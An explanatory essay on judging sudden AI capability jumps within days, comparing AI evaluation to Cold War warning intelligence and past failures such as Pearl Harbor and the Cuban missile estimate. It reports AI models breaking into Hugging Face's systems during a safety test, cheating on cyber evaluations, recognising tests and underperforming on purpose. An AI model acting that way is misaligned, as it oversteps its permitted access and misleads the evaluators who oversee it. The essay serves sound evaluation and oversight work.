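# Rapid assessment of sudden AI capability jumps under time pressure

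## What a rapid assessment of an AI model is, and why it is wanted in days

A rapid assessment is a judgment about an AI model, or about an incident involving one, that experts produce in days because someone has to act before a full evaluation could finish. It is usually needed when a company releases a model that looks far more capable than the earlier trend suggested (a capability jump), or when an AI system causes harm that nobody ordered. Officials must then say how dangerous the system is while most of the evidence is still missing.

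Both came at nearly the same time in July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that the model had been available for only hours, and that early scores and viral demonstrations might overstate how well it worked. Moonshot planned to put the model's files online on 27 July, eleven days later. Meanwhile, news emerged that during a safety test, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the break-in as the most important news of the week, above the quarrel between Washington and Beijing over whose models the world should use.

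### Who makes the judgment, and who uses it

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this work. AISI says its mission is "to equip governments with a scientific understanding" of the risks of advanced AI. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

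Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the European Union, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Commission can take a while to get access to a model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the Commission announced an access agreement for Anthropic's Mythos on 1 June, though the model had launched in April.

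Outside government there are independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research, which specialises in models that deceive or evade control.

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists the readers of these judgments as policy-makers, AI companies deciding whether to deploy a model, national security partners and the public. A hospital's security chief wants to know whether to patch this week, while a minister may want to know whether to call the developer.

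### Capability, safeguards and how testers measure them

How dangerous a model is in use depends on its capability and its safeguards, which are easily confused. Capability is what the model can do, such as find a flaw in a web browser and write a program that exploits it. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines safeguards as the technical measures developers use to try to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Examples include trained refusals and output filters. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, often just a cleverly worded prompt.

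Testers prefer to measure capability with the safeguards off. Ordinary safety training masks abilities that even a poorly funded attacker could recover with a jailbreak or a little retraining, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. NIST notes that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists a version without refusals among the things an outside evaluator needs.

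This point is strongest for a model with open weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and alter it, including its safeguards. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that no ban can recall the copies afterwards. For such a model, the capability finding matters most, and the assessment must be finished before the weights are published.

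Testers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For cyberattacks, they also use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a whole attack step by step. A score from either means little without a baseline of earlier models' results on the same tests under the same conditions.

It also depends on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. UK AISI notes that tests cap an agent's steps, time or spending to stay affordable and comparable, and that until recently a larger budget rarely changed the result, but now it does. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) allowed for each task, and estimated the length of cyber task that each model completes four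 times out of five, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For one recent model, that length rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. On AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model tested reached the end with fewer than 30 million tokens.

If a model's score is still climbing when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what it can do. A success in a hurried test shows that the model can do the task, provided it did not cheat or see the answers in its training data. A failure after two days of testing shows much less, because the budget may have run out before the model reached its limit.

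### What is true and what to do about it

An assessment reports what a model can do, in whose hands, and how confident the testers are. Deciding how to respond is a separate step, which might lead to a warning to patch software, a request for delay, a trade restriction or no action. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who separate the people running the tests from those deciding on release, so that the testers are not under direct pressure from the project. The White House order makes a similar separation on paper, since it lets the NSA's director classify a model but creates no licence or permit for releasing one. In practice the separation looks less firm, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

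The separation matters because a minister can be right to act on a danger that the assessors think unlikely. An assessment can wrongly find no serious danger (a miss) or wrongly find one (a false alarm). Suppose that a miss does harm M, that needless action does harm F, and that acting on a real danger averts the harm. If p is the probability that the danger is real, acting has the lower expected harm when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M). If a miss does nine times as much harm as needless action, the threshold is 10 per cent.

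The assessors should give the minister their best estimate of p, without raising it to be safe. If they raise it and the minister also sets a low threshold to be safe, the caution is counted twice and nobody can see where it was added. Caution in choosing what to test doesn't cause this problem. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may send too many models on for closer testing, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test.

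### What a full evaluation involves

In a full evaluation, specialists first work out how an attack would unfold and which steps are hard for people today. Testers then build tasks around those steps before running the model. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of assessment by how close each comes to the real harm.

A relative capability assessment compares the new model with older ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model removes a particular obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. It adds manual testing, expert review and further rounds of elicitation, so it takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, or longer if they find something odd. A threat simulation plays out a large part of a threat scenario. For example, novices might attempt a harmless stand-in for a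 dangerous biological procedure, some with the model's help and some without. The Forum gives no standard duration for these simulations. It calls them "extremely resource intensive" and therefore doubts whether every model can have one.

Those timings come from developers, who know their models well and can query them as much as they like. An outside body has more to set up. US AISI (2024), as CAISI was then known, and its British partner jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 model before release. Their report has separate sections on the design of the agent (the software that lets a model use tools and take actions), the number and cost of repeated attempts, statistical uncertainty, and the reading of transcripts (step-by-step records of what the model did). Each of these takes staff time, including transcript reading, which is how testers learn whether a success was genuine.

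Assessments by evaluators who work inside a company are among the slowest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six that would spend four months at OpenAI, following models through training, testing and internal use. The White House order allows for a period in between, in which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

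### Why there are only days

An assessment can be urgent because an intruder is still inside a network, or because a developer has announced the date it will put a model's weights online. Speed also matters because buyers and ministers will rely on the launch-day scores if no official judgment appears in the first week.

The rest of the time pressure comes from the conditions testers work under. In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had far less time with a model before release than they used to, "in some cases just days instead of weeks". Testers often reach the model through a single connection shared with other testers, and the developer limits its traffic. Ten attempts at a task, each with a budget of 30 million tokens, can use 300 million tokens, so a tester can hit the usage cap long before finishing one cyber range. Testers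 whose access depends on the developer's goodwill are in a weak position to ask for more.

Testing costs are also rising, and better models will push them up further. UK AISI found that the computing a model needs for a task grows roughly with the time a skilled person would need: thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's, and billions for a week's. Longer tests are now needed to tell models apart, because models score so highly on the older, shorter ones that their results barely differ.

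Harder test material is also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular security benchmark. Building it responsibly would require buying details of unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

The models' behaviour adds to the testers' work. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. A tester who skips the transcripts to save a day may publish a score inflated by cheating.

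More time before release would not solve every problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. That is a good argument for putting evaluators inside companies, but fast judgments would still be necessary because a foreign developer may refuse to admit evaluators, and incidents can happen before a pilot scheme is in place.

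### What makes a fast judgment credible

People who did not take part in a rapid assessment will believe it more readily if they can check the evidence. The US government did not consistently make such evidence public in 2026. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its test findings, and in August Khanna (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, complained to the Commerce Department that some CAISI results were no longer public. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework, also in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Later in the autumn, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined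 to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two good reasons for withholding some information: certain details would help malicious actors, and others are commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to let outsiders such as METR see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. This helps, but readers must then trust the outsiders, and Brookings offers a fair caution in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

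So it matters who the evaluators are. Anthropic requires that they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally, but it still chooses whom to admit. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about the field's independence as well as its science. Government assessment raises concerns too. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and rules on who meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers they would assess, but concedes that this would add time, a drawback when the assessment has to be rapid.

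A credible judgment also includes a statement of its uncertainty, which takes almost no extra effort. Testers can give error margins, name the budget at which they stopped and list what they did not try, but they need the freedom to report this. Apollo Research secured OpenAI's agreement that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work there, and Apollo regards that right as essential to the pilot.

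Finally, the results have to reach decision-makers before they decide. In the Just Security article, a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat inside the Commerce Department for months while its leadership hesitated. By contrast, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release and four days before its weights were due to be released.

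The deadline makes the other requirements harder to meet. Reproducing a result, running older models for comparison, reading transcripts and hearing out a colleague who disagrees each take hours or days that the assessor may not have. The assessor therefore has to decide which of these review steps can be shortened without making the answer untrustworthy.

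## How warning intelligence judges a threat before it is certain

Warning intelligence is the work of telling a government whether another country is about to attack. Its analysts had to make urgent judgments from partial evidence, on a deadline set by the attacker, long before anyone had to assess an AI model in a week. Cynthia Grabo did this work for the US Department of Defense for 30 years and wrote a textbook on it. Analysts trained on the textbook for decades before it was released to the public as *Anticipating Surprise*.

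### How analysts make and read an indicator list

In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Grabo traces the practice to the Cold War threats of the late 1940s, above all the Berlin blockade. Small groups of analysts began to list the things a foreign power might do before going to war. Each item on the list is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. Grabo thought "indication" was a good word for this because an indication only suggests what may come. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, an interagency Watch Committee began meeting every week to judge such signs, and it lasted 25 years.

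Analysts can make a list of indicators by working backwards from the event. An army that means to invade has to call up reservists, move ammunition and prepare for casualties, and outsiders can see some of this. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) gives the example of field hospitals that Russia set up near the Ukrainian border days before its 2022 invasion. They were a good indicator because an army that is only bluffing has less use for them.

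Political dangers take more imagination. In *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, Davis (2003) imagines analysts who assume that a friendly government will survive as long as its security forces stay loyal. Davis would have them ask what else might decide whether it survives, such as public anger over the economy, and what events could set off that anger. They would choose signs to watch only after that, and Davis suggests informal newsletters, church sermons and the price of rice.

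A blank entry on the list can mean that nothing is happening or that nobody has looked. Analysts can also come to treat a list's assumptions as fact. Copple writes that before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence had an informal checklist based on the assumption that Egypt would not attack without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles, so it watched the airfields while Egypt's ground forces prepared to cross the Suez Canal.

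That checklist also failed to separate what an adversary can do from what it intends to do. Israeli analysts treated a missing capability as evidence about Egypt's intention. Grabo discusses military indications and political factors separately before combining them. That order makes sense because a satellite can count tanks, but an intention may be known only to a few people and can change overnight. If analysts judge capability and intention together, strong evidence about one can hide how little they know about the other.

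### Why more facts do not settle the matter

Studies have often found that the facts were available but analysts misjudged them, so Grabo rejects the idea that warning fails mainly for lack of information. A flood of reports slows analysis, and too many confirming signs can make analysts suspicious, because they expect an enemy planning a surprise to be less obvious. Grabo thinks the most accurate warnings usually come from people who have followed a situation for weeks or months. During a crisis, the analysts handling current reports spend their days reading, briefing and attending meetings, so Grabo recommends keeping a few others free of those demands. An AI oversight body could likewise choose someone who knows the developer's earlier models well and excuse them from launch-week briefings.

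A warning is therefore a judgment of probability. How far a sign should shift that judgment depends on how much more often it appears when the danger is real than when it is not, a property that intelligence analysts call diagnosticity. In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if the danger is real ÷ chance of the sign if it is not).

Suppose the probability that a danger is real starts at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19, and each warning sign is twice as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. If the signs are independent, one raises the probability to just under 10 per cent, two raise it to 17 per cent, and five raise it to 63 per cent. A minister whose threshold for acting is 10 per cent should therefore act on the second sign, though someone who wanted to be sure would still be waiting after the fifth.

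### Why certainty comes too late

Copple sat in on a meeting where American military planners tried to define "unambiguous warning", meaning a sign of coming war that nobody could mistake. After more than 90 minutes they disagreed more than when they began. Copple concludes that planners should base their plans on ambiguous warning rather than rely on such a sign. An opponent can always add contrary evidence, as Egypt did in 1973 by announcing that it had released 20,000 reservists.

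Defensive measures also take time. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, draws on earlier work about Vietnam to explain that a warning loses value once too little time remains to act on it. The last useful date for a warning is the date of the event minus the time needed to respond. If hospitals had needed a week to patch their systems before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, they would have needed a warning by 20 July, three days before the joint British and American assessment appeared.

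### Strategic and tactical warning

Davis separates warnings by how specific they are. Tactical warning concerns a particular event, including who will strike, where, when and how. Strategic warning concerns the kind of danger and whether it is growing, well before there are signs of any particular attack. Other writers distinguish the two by timing. Grabo calls a warning tactical when the attack has begun or the forces can no longer be called back, and strategic when leaders still have time to respond.

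Davis's version is more useful for AI. An assessment of a new model can give strategic warning, for example that a small criminal group could now run an attack that used to need a skilled team. It can't predict which hospital the group will target. When an intruder is already inside a network, the people assessing the incident also have to give tactical warning.

A warning can be useful even without a date or a target. Davis gives the example of a homeowner who doesn't know when a burglar will come but can still fit lights, locks and an alarm. Davis also cites scholars who argue that a prepared government with no warning of an attack will limit the damage better than one that is warned but unprepared. Analysts should therefore aim to limit damage rather than to predict correctly, and should generally choose which threats to study by how much harm they could do rather than by how likely they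 are.

### A warning that nobody accepts

Grabo treats it as an axiom that a warning is useless if it stays in the analyst's mind. The decision-maker must receive it, "must know that he has been warned", and must trust the source enough to act.

Officials may not act even on a warning they believe. Davis reads the public record before the attacks of 11 September 2001 as showing that intelligence agencies gave strategic warning and that officials received and believed it. The government still did not take protective measures that matched the warning. Some observers call this an "inconvenient warning" because officials accepted the threat, though less firmly than if they had reached the conclusion themselves, and would not accept the political and economic consequences of acting on it.

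Davis wants policy officials involved from the start, choosing which threats to study and sharing ownership of the indicator lists. This is in tension with the rule that the people who assess an AI model should not also decide what to do about it. Davis acknowledges the risk, recalling that officials and analysts did not always keep to their roles during the Vietnam War. But a 1996 commission on American intelligence judged that officials ignoring analysis disconnected from their work was a bigger problem than analysts being biased by close relations with officials.

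Ministers can help choose the warning signs before any particular AI model arrives, and say which ones would make them act. Once the model has arrived, only the assessors should judge whether those signs are present. A minister who helped set the threshold will find it harder to dismiss the result.

### Betts's case that failures will continue

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that no reorganisation will end failures of this kind, because evidence is ambiguous, judgment is ambivalent and reforms fade after they are introduced. Some of the usual remedies take more time than leaders have, and others fix old errors but cause new ones.

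Worst-case analysis is the simplest example. Analysts who assume the worst miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms, which damage their credibility. Another remedy is to have rival experts argue in front of the leader. Betts objects that with poor data and little time, such debate strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and that a non-expert leader has trouble choosing between experts who disagree. A minister listening to two teams of AI testers three days after a launch would be in this position.

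Betts also writes in his notes that American leaders went wrong in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 partly because they attended to the latest raw reports and neglected finished analysis. He attributes the failure over the 1973 war largely to the opposite error, in which finished analysis led people to disregard the warning signs. A rule to trust one over the other would have helped in one crisis and done harm in the other.

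Dujmovic (2007), reviewing Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence*, gives more of these trade-offs, such as those between accuracy and speed and between sharing information and keeping it secret. After 2001, for instance, a commission recommended more centres where agencies would pool their analysis. Betts replied that the centres would reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to the flow of information.

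Betts's original article, which Kitchens quotes in *Crisis and Intelligence*, attributes the crucial mistakes most often to the decision-makers who read the intelligence, occasionally to analysts, and seldom to collectors of information. According to the abstract of *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (2024), Betts left the field to explain why major failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always somewhere in the system beforehand.

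### How much better practice can help

Others put more faith in training and method. Davis wanted more analysts working on strategic warning and better techniques for weighing evidence. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* quotes an analyst who took about 20 years to fully appreciate structured analysis and came to see it as a safeguard against relying on private reasoning, loose debate among colleagues and the boss's opinion.

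According to War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake*, a review that Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence, began in 2003 found that American intelligence had called events correctly about three times in four. How good that rate is depends on how hard the calls were, and the wrong calls could still include disasters.

Betts and Davis disagree less than they seem to. Betts accepts that better procedures improve analysis marginally, and Davis concedes that a theory of successful warning is "well beyond reach". If the quality of the evidence stays the same, moving the threshold for raising an alarm only trades misses against false alarms, but better evidence can reduce both. Betts's argument is therefore strongest when nobody can improve the evidence before the deadline.

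### Grading a warning in three parts

Ikani thinks that much of this debate suffers from sorting warnings into successes and failures. A warning process can work well in one place and break down in another, and a single verdict hides where the fault was. Ikani grades each process on three dimensions:

- **Analytical:** whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time.
- **Process:** whether the warning reached people who could act, soon enough for them to do so.
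- **Political:** whether those people took it seriously and considered a response on its merits.

Each dimension has five grades: full success, near success, a moderate mix of success and failure, significant failure and complete failure. Grading the dimensions separately helps in cases like CAISI's stalled DeepSeek-R1 results, where a single verdict of "failure" might lead someone to reform the testing even though the fault lay in what happened afterwards.

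The dimensions can also conflict. Ikani points out that getting findings to decision-makers faster leaves analysts less time to be accurate, and that analysts may oversimplify their findings to persuade leaders. In a rapid assessment, analysts are strongly tempted to sacrifice accuracy for speed and to oversimplify.

The political grade is the hardest to assign. Ikani counts the American warning about Ukraine in 2022 as a success because the Biden administration accepted it, even though the invasion went ahead. France and Germany remained unconvinced, partly because they remembered the American error about Iraq's weapons. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* agrees that the warning was right but says the response did not match its urgency. Both judgments can be correct, because Ikani's standard requires only that leaders consider action. That is fair to the analysts,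 who don't control what happens next, but lenient on the government as a whole.

### A short indicator list for AI cyber capability

The list below illustrates how warning intelligence applies to one danger, that a new model can carry out cyberattacks well beyond what the earlier trend predicted. An oversight body would want a longer list.

| Sign | What it would show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
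| The model completes a cyber range that no earlier model finished | It can carry out a whole attack, not just isolated steps | Testers gave it a larger budget than earlier models had, or it cheated |
| It finds and exploits flaws in software that it cannot have seen in training | Its skill extends to new targets | The flaws resemble well-known ones, or the answers had leaked |
| The cost of a completed attack falls sharply | Poorer and less skilled attackers can afford it | The developer is selling access at a loss, or someone wrote better agent software that would help older models too |
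| The developer delays release or admits only selected security firms | Its private tests alarmed it | It lacks computing power, has legal worries or wants publicity |
| Investigators see intruders exploit newly announced flaws within hours | Attackers are already using such a model | The attackers used ordinary automation, or defenders have become better at spotting them |

Only the first four signs are likely to help in the week of a launch. The fifth appears after the damage has begun, but it is listed because it can confirm a judgment and may reveal a danger that the tests missed.

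Some of the signs depend on others. If a developer announces a record score on a cyber range and restricts access to the model because of that score, an assessor should count the two as one piece of evidence. An outside team's result on its own range would add much more.

Each entry also needs a number fixed in advance, such as "the cost falls to a tenth of the previous model's on the same range," because people could argue on the day about whether a cost had fallen "sharply." Davis's signposts also include signs of decreasing danger. Here, one such sign would be a model's score on an unpublished cyber range levelling off near older models' scores well before the testing budget runs out.

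### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007) quotes Betts comparing the work of soldiers and intelligence officers to Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player can see the other's pieces or moves. AI assessors with access to a model are better placed, because they can run it a hundred times, change one condition and run it again. Analysts watching the Egyptian army's preparations could not repeat them with fewer missiles. AI assessors can therefore produce new evidence about capability instead of waiting for signs, and new evidence is the one thing that can reduce both misses and false alarms.

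The advantage is smaller when the developer controls the information. It may not disclose that its model saw the test answers in training, or that a stronger version is running internally. A foreign developer may give no access until it publishes the weights. Warning analysts expect an enemy to hide things, but a company's silence is harder to interpret, because it may be protecting trade secrets, avoiding embarrassment or following its lawyers' advice.

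AI indicators also go out of date faster than military ones. Armies will need fuel and field hospitals for a long time, but new models soon become too capable for a cyber benchmark to measure. A year-old list may set off an alarm for an ordinary model, or consist of tests that can no longer show a jump, so every entry should have a review date.

The most troubling difference is that a model may behave differently when tested. Egypt held yearly exercises near the canal so that Israeli analysts would see troop movements there as routine. A model that recognises a test and performs below its ability would mislead its assessors in a similar way, even if no one planned it. Repeating the same test will not expose this, since the model may underperform each time. Testers have to vary the conditions, for instance by removing clues that a task is a test.

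Assessors also have to treat intention differently for AI. In the classic cases, analysts studied one government and a few leaders. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the intentions of everyone who downloads it matter, and no agency can study them all. Some of those people will certainly want to do harm, so the assessor should focus on what the model would let them do and how many of them could afford it. An incident in which a model acted without instructions is harder to assess, because the assessor must also ask what the model tends to do on its own.

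## Where hurried judgments went wrong in the past

After a disastrous misjudgment, governments usually hold an inquiry into what officials knew, when they knew it and what they neglected to check. The records are especially full for Pearl Harbor, the Soviet missiles in Cuba, the 1973 attack on Israel, the Challenger launch and the American estimate of Iraq's weapons. Someone with a week to assess an AI model can use these cases to ask whether the deadline caused each error, or whether the same people would have made it with another month.

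### Pearl Harbor, 1941

Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the fleet, and General Walter Short commanded the Army forces assigned to protect it. Their superiors in Washington had sent both men warnings on 27 November, so they had ten days to prepare.

American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic messages, under the code name Magic. The CIA's forerunner, the Central Intelligence Group, traced what happened to this information in *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), its study of the congressional inquiry. In November Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to report at least twice a week on the ships in harbour. Washington finished translating that message on 3 December, but nobody sent it to Hawaii. The Army kept Magic from its field commanders because it thought its own codes insecure,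 and its intelligence chief believed the Navy would tell Short anything important. Two admirals in Washington thought Kimmel was receiving Magic, and in more than six months neither found out whether he was.

Kimmel and Short also communicated poorly with each other. Between 3 and 6 December, Kimmel heard four times that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes, which nearly every witness regarded as a sign of imminent war. He did not tell Short. According to the Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995), he also did not tell Short that American listeners had lost track of several Japanese carriers. Short wrongly assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel wrongly assumed that the Army had its radar, guns and fighters on alert.

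Short later testified that the news about the codes would have affected him more than anything else. His claim is open to doubt, because one of his intelligence officers had heard the news by about 3 December and may have told him.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained why the clues to the attack on Pearl Harbor looked weaker at the time than they do in hindsight. She called evidence that points to an adversary's action a signal, and the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it noise. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she found that the clues were scattered among several agencies and mixed with others that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Her 1965 article *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* adds that Admiral Kimmel's staff had checked seven reports of Japanese submarines in the week before the attack, all of which were false.

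More time would have helped in places. Wohlstetter notes that one intercepted message waited 54 days for translation. On the morning of the attack, Army radar detected the attackers more than 130 miles out, but the officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers. The failure, though, was that in ten days nobody took the few minutes needed to confirm that the people who needed a fact had it and understood it. Kimmel and Short would probably have kept making the same assumptions about each other even with another week. The congressional committee doubted that more intelligence would have changed what they did.

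Two agencies that share an AI assessment run the same risk if each takes it for granted that the other has read the transcripts.

### Cuba, September 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping large quantities of arms to Cuba. On 19 September the CIA and other American intelligence agencies published a joint estimate, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). *The Military Buildup in Cuba* judged that the arms were mainly for defending Fidel Castro's government. It considered whether Moscow might install ballistic missiles that could reach the United States, and concluded that this would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba.

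Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA board responsible for such estimates, defended this one two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He wrote that the work went faster than usual but was far from a crash job. The draft still went through all the normal stages of review, of which there were at least eight, so the deadline does not explain the error.

Kent's main argument is that the evidence did not exist yet. In the six months before the missiles were discovered, the agencies collected more than a thousand pieces of information from people on the ground. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made analysts stop and think, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong. The analysts relied instead on precedent,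 which suggested that Soviet leaders would avoid so great a risk. Kent wrote that they missed the decision to take it "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

John McCone, the director of the CIA, correctly guessed that the Soviets were putting ballistic missiles in Cuba. He reasoned that they had installed anti-aircraft missiles there to hide something worse from American planes. But Fred Greene notes in an essay the CIA reprinted that the Soviets had sent the same anti-aircraft missiles to Indonesia and Iraq. Their presence in Cuba was therefore weak evidence of a ballistic missile base, and McCone's being right doesn't prove that his colleagues should have accepted his argument.

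Kent's defence is weaker on the estimate's main assumption. Smith (2007) observes in *The Perils of Analysis* that the conclusion depended on Soviet leaders understanding how angry Castro's revolution had made Americans. Nothing in Kent's article suggests that anyone tested this assumption. The analysts also seem not to have considered that Khrushchev might expect the missiles, once ready to fire, to deter an American attack. Smith admits that explicitly checking assumptions might not have changed the forecast. But it would at least have shown readers the estimate's weak point.

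Officials could also have gathered better evidence. Holland (2005), in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, describes a White House meeting on 10 September at which officials, afraid that Cuba would shoot down a U-2, restricted the planes to international waters and short trips over central and eastern Cuba. Recognisable missile equipment reached San Cristóbal, in the west, on 17 or 18 September, but the Americans did not find it until 15 October. Wohlstetter, working from public testimony, had attributed the gap largely to bad weather and a belief that the Soviets could not build so fast. The records Holland used show that the restriction mattered more, though bad weather delayed the flights further.

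The estimate then made it harder to get the evidence that would have corrected it. Holland writes that the acting CIA director objected to the flight restrictions but could not reverse them, especially once the estimate had reaffirmed that missiles were unlikely. Meanwhile, officials cited the photographs from the restricted flights to rebut critics who suspected missiles. At a meeting on 4 October, McCone pointed out that no plane had covered the western end of the island for more than a month.

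More drafting time before 19 September would have achieved little. A flight over San Cristóbal in the last week of September might have settled the question. An AI oversight body could make a similar mistake if it announced that tests had found nothing alarming after the developer had blocked the most important ones.

The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* nevertheless ranks the estimate among the "greatest estimative blunders" in the history of American intelligence. That label describes the result fairly but is harsh on analysts who had so little direct evidence.

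### Six days in October

President John F. Kennedy then had to decide quickly how to respond to the photographs. Caddell (2017), in *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, says that the U-2 brought back 928 pictures and that analysts identified the missiles the next day. Kennedy kept the discovery secret while a small group of advisers worked on the response.

On the first day of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Pentagon officials went off to study an air strike and a possible invasion, while the State Department looked for a way to act without surprising and losing allies, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. At a later meeting, recorded in the National Security Council's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting*, General Maxwell Taylor still argued for an air strike. Kennedy himself raised the main drawback of a blockade, which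 was that about fifty missiles might be ready to fire by mid-December if the United States did nothing else to destroy the sites. On 20 October, after five hours of discussion, he chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine.

In the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), Kennedy recalled that about 15 advisers had frequently changed their minds over five or six days. He said that if they had needed to act within the first 24 hours, they would probably have chosen less prudently. The quarantine left room for stronger measures if it failed. Wohlstetter similarly argued that the United States could act on an uncertain warning because it had divided its response into small steps.

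Those steps protected the United States from an intelligence error that the deliberations had not corrected. According to a first-hand account in Time, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended on 27 October that the United States attack Cuba within 36 hours. Like the CIA, they believed that the nuclear warheads had not yet arrived, but 162 were already on the island. The Americans did not learn this for 30 years.

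October 1962 is the clearest of these episodes in which more time improved a decision, but it is a flattering example, partly because Kennedy was judging his own success. George points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* that Kennedy could deliberate only because the U-2 had found the missiles before they were operational. Bernstein reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that critics thought Kennedy should at least have tried private diplomacy first. Wohlstetter suggests that a wider range of experts might have helped to interpret Khrushchev's letters, which very few people saw because of the secrecy.

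Agreement among advisers does not prove much. Kennedy said in an interview that his advisers had been unanimous before the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and that their advice had been wrong.

### Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of 6 October 1973. Most of Israel's army was made up of reservists, and Copple writes that Israel expected 48 hours of unmistakable warning in which to call them up. Its leaders did not realise until 5 October that the Egyptian build-up was more than the usual yearly exercise, and they ordered a partial call-up only on the morning of the attack.

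A commission chaired by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, published its first findings on the 1973 Yom Kippur War in April 1974. It blamed military intelligence for clinging to the assumptions that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft and missiles, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis called these assumptions "the Concept".

The belief was originally based on good information about Egyptian thinking. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his generals to prepare for a limited war without waiting for all the weapons they wanted, and Israeli intelligence kept relying on the outdated assumption. Copple reports that its director, Eli Zeira, thought the Egyptian air force could not be ready before the winter of 1973.

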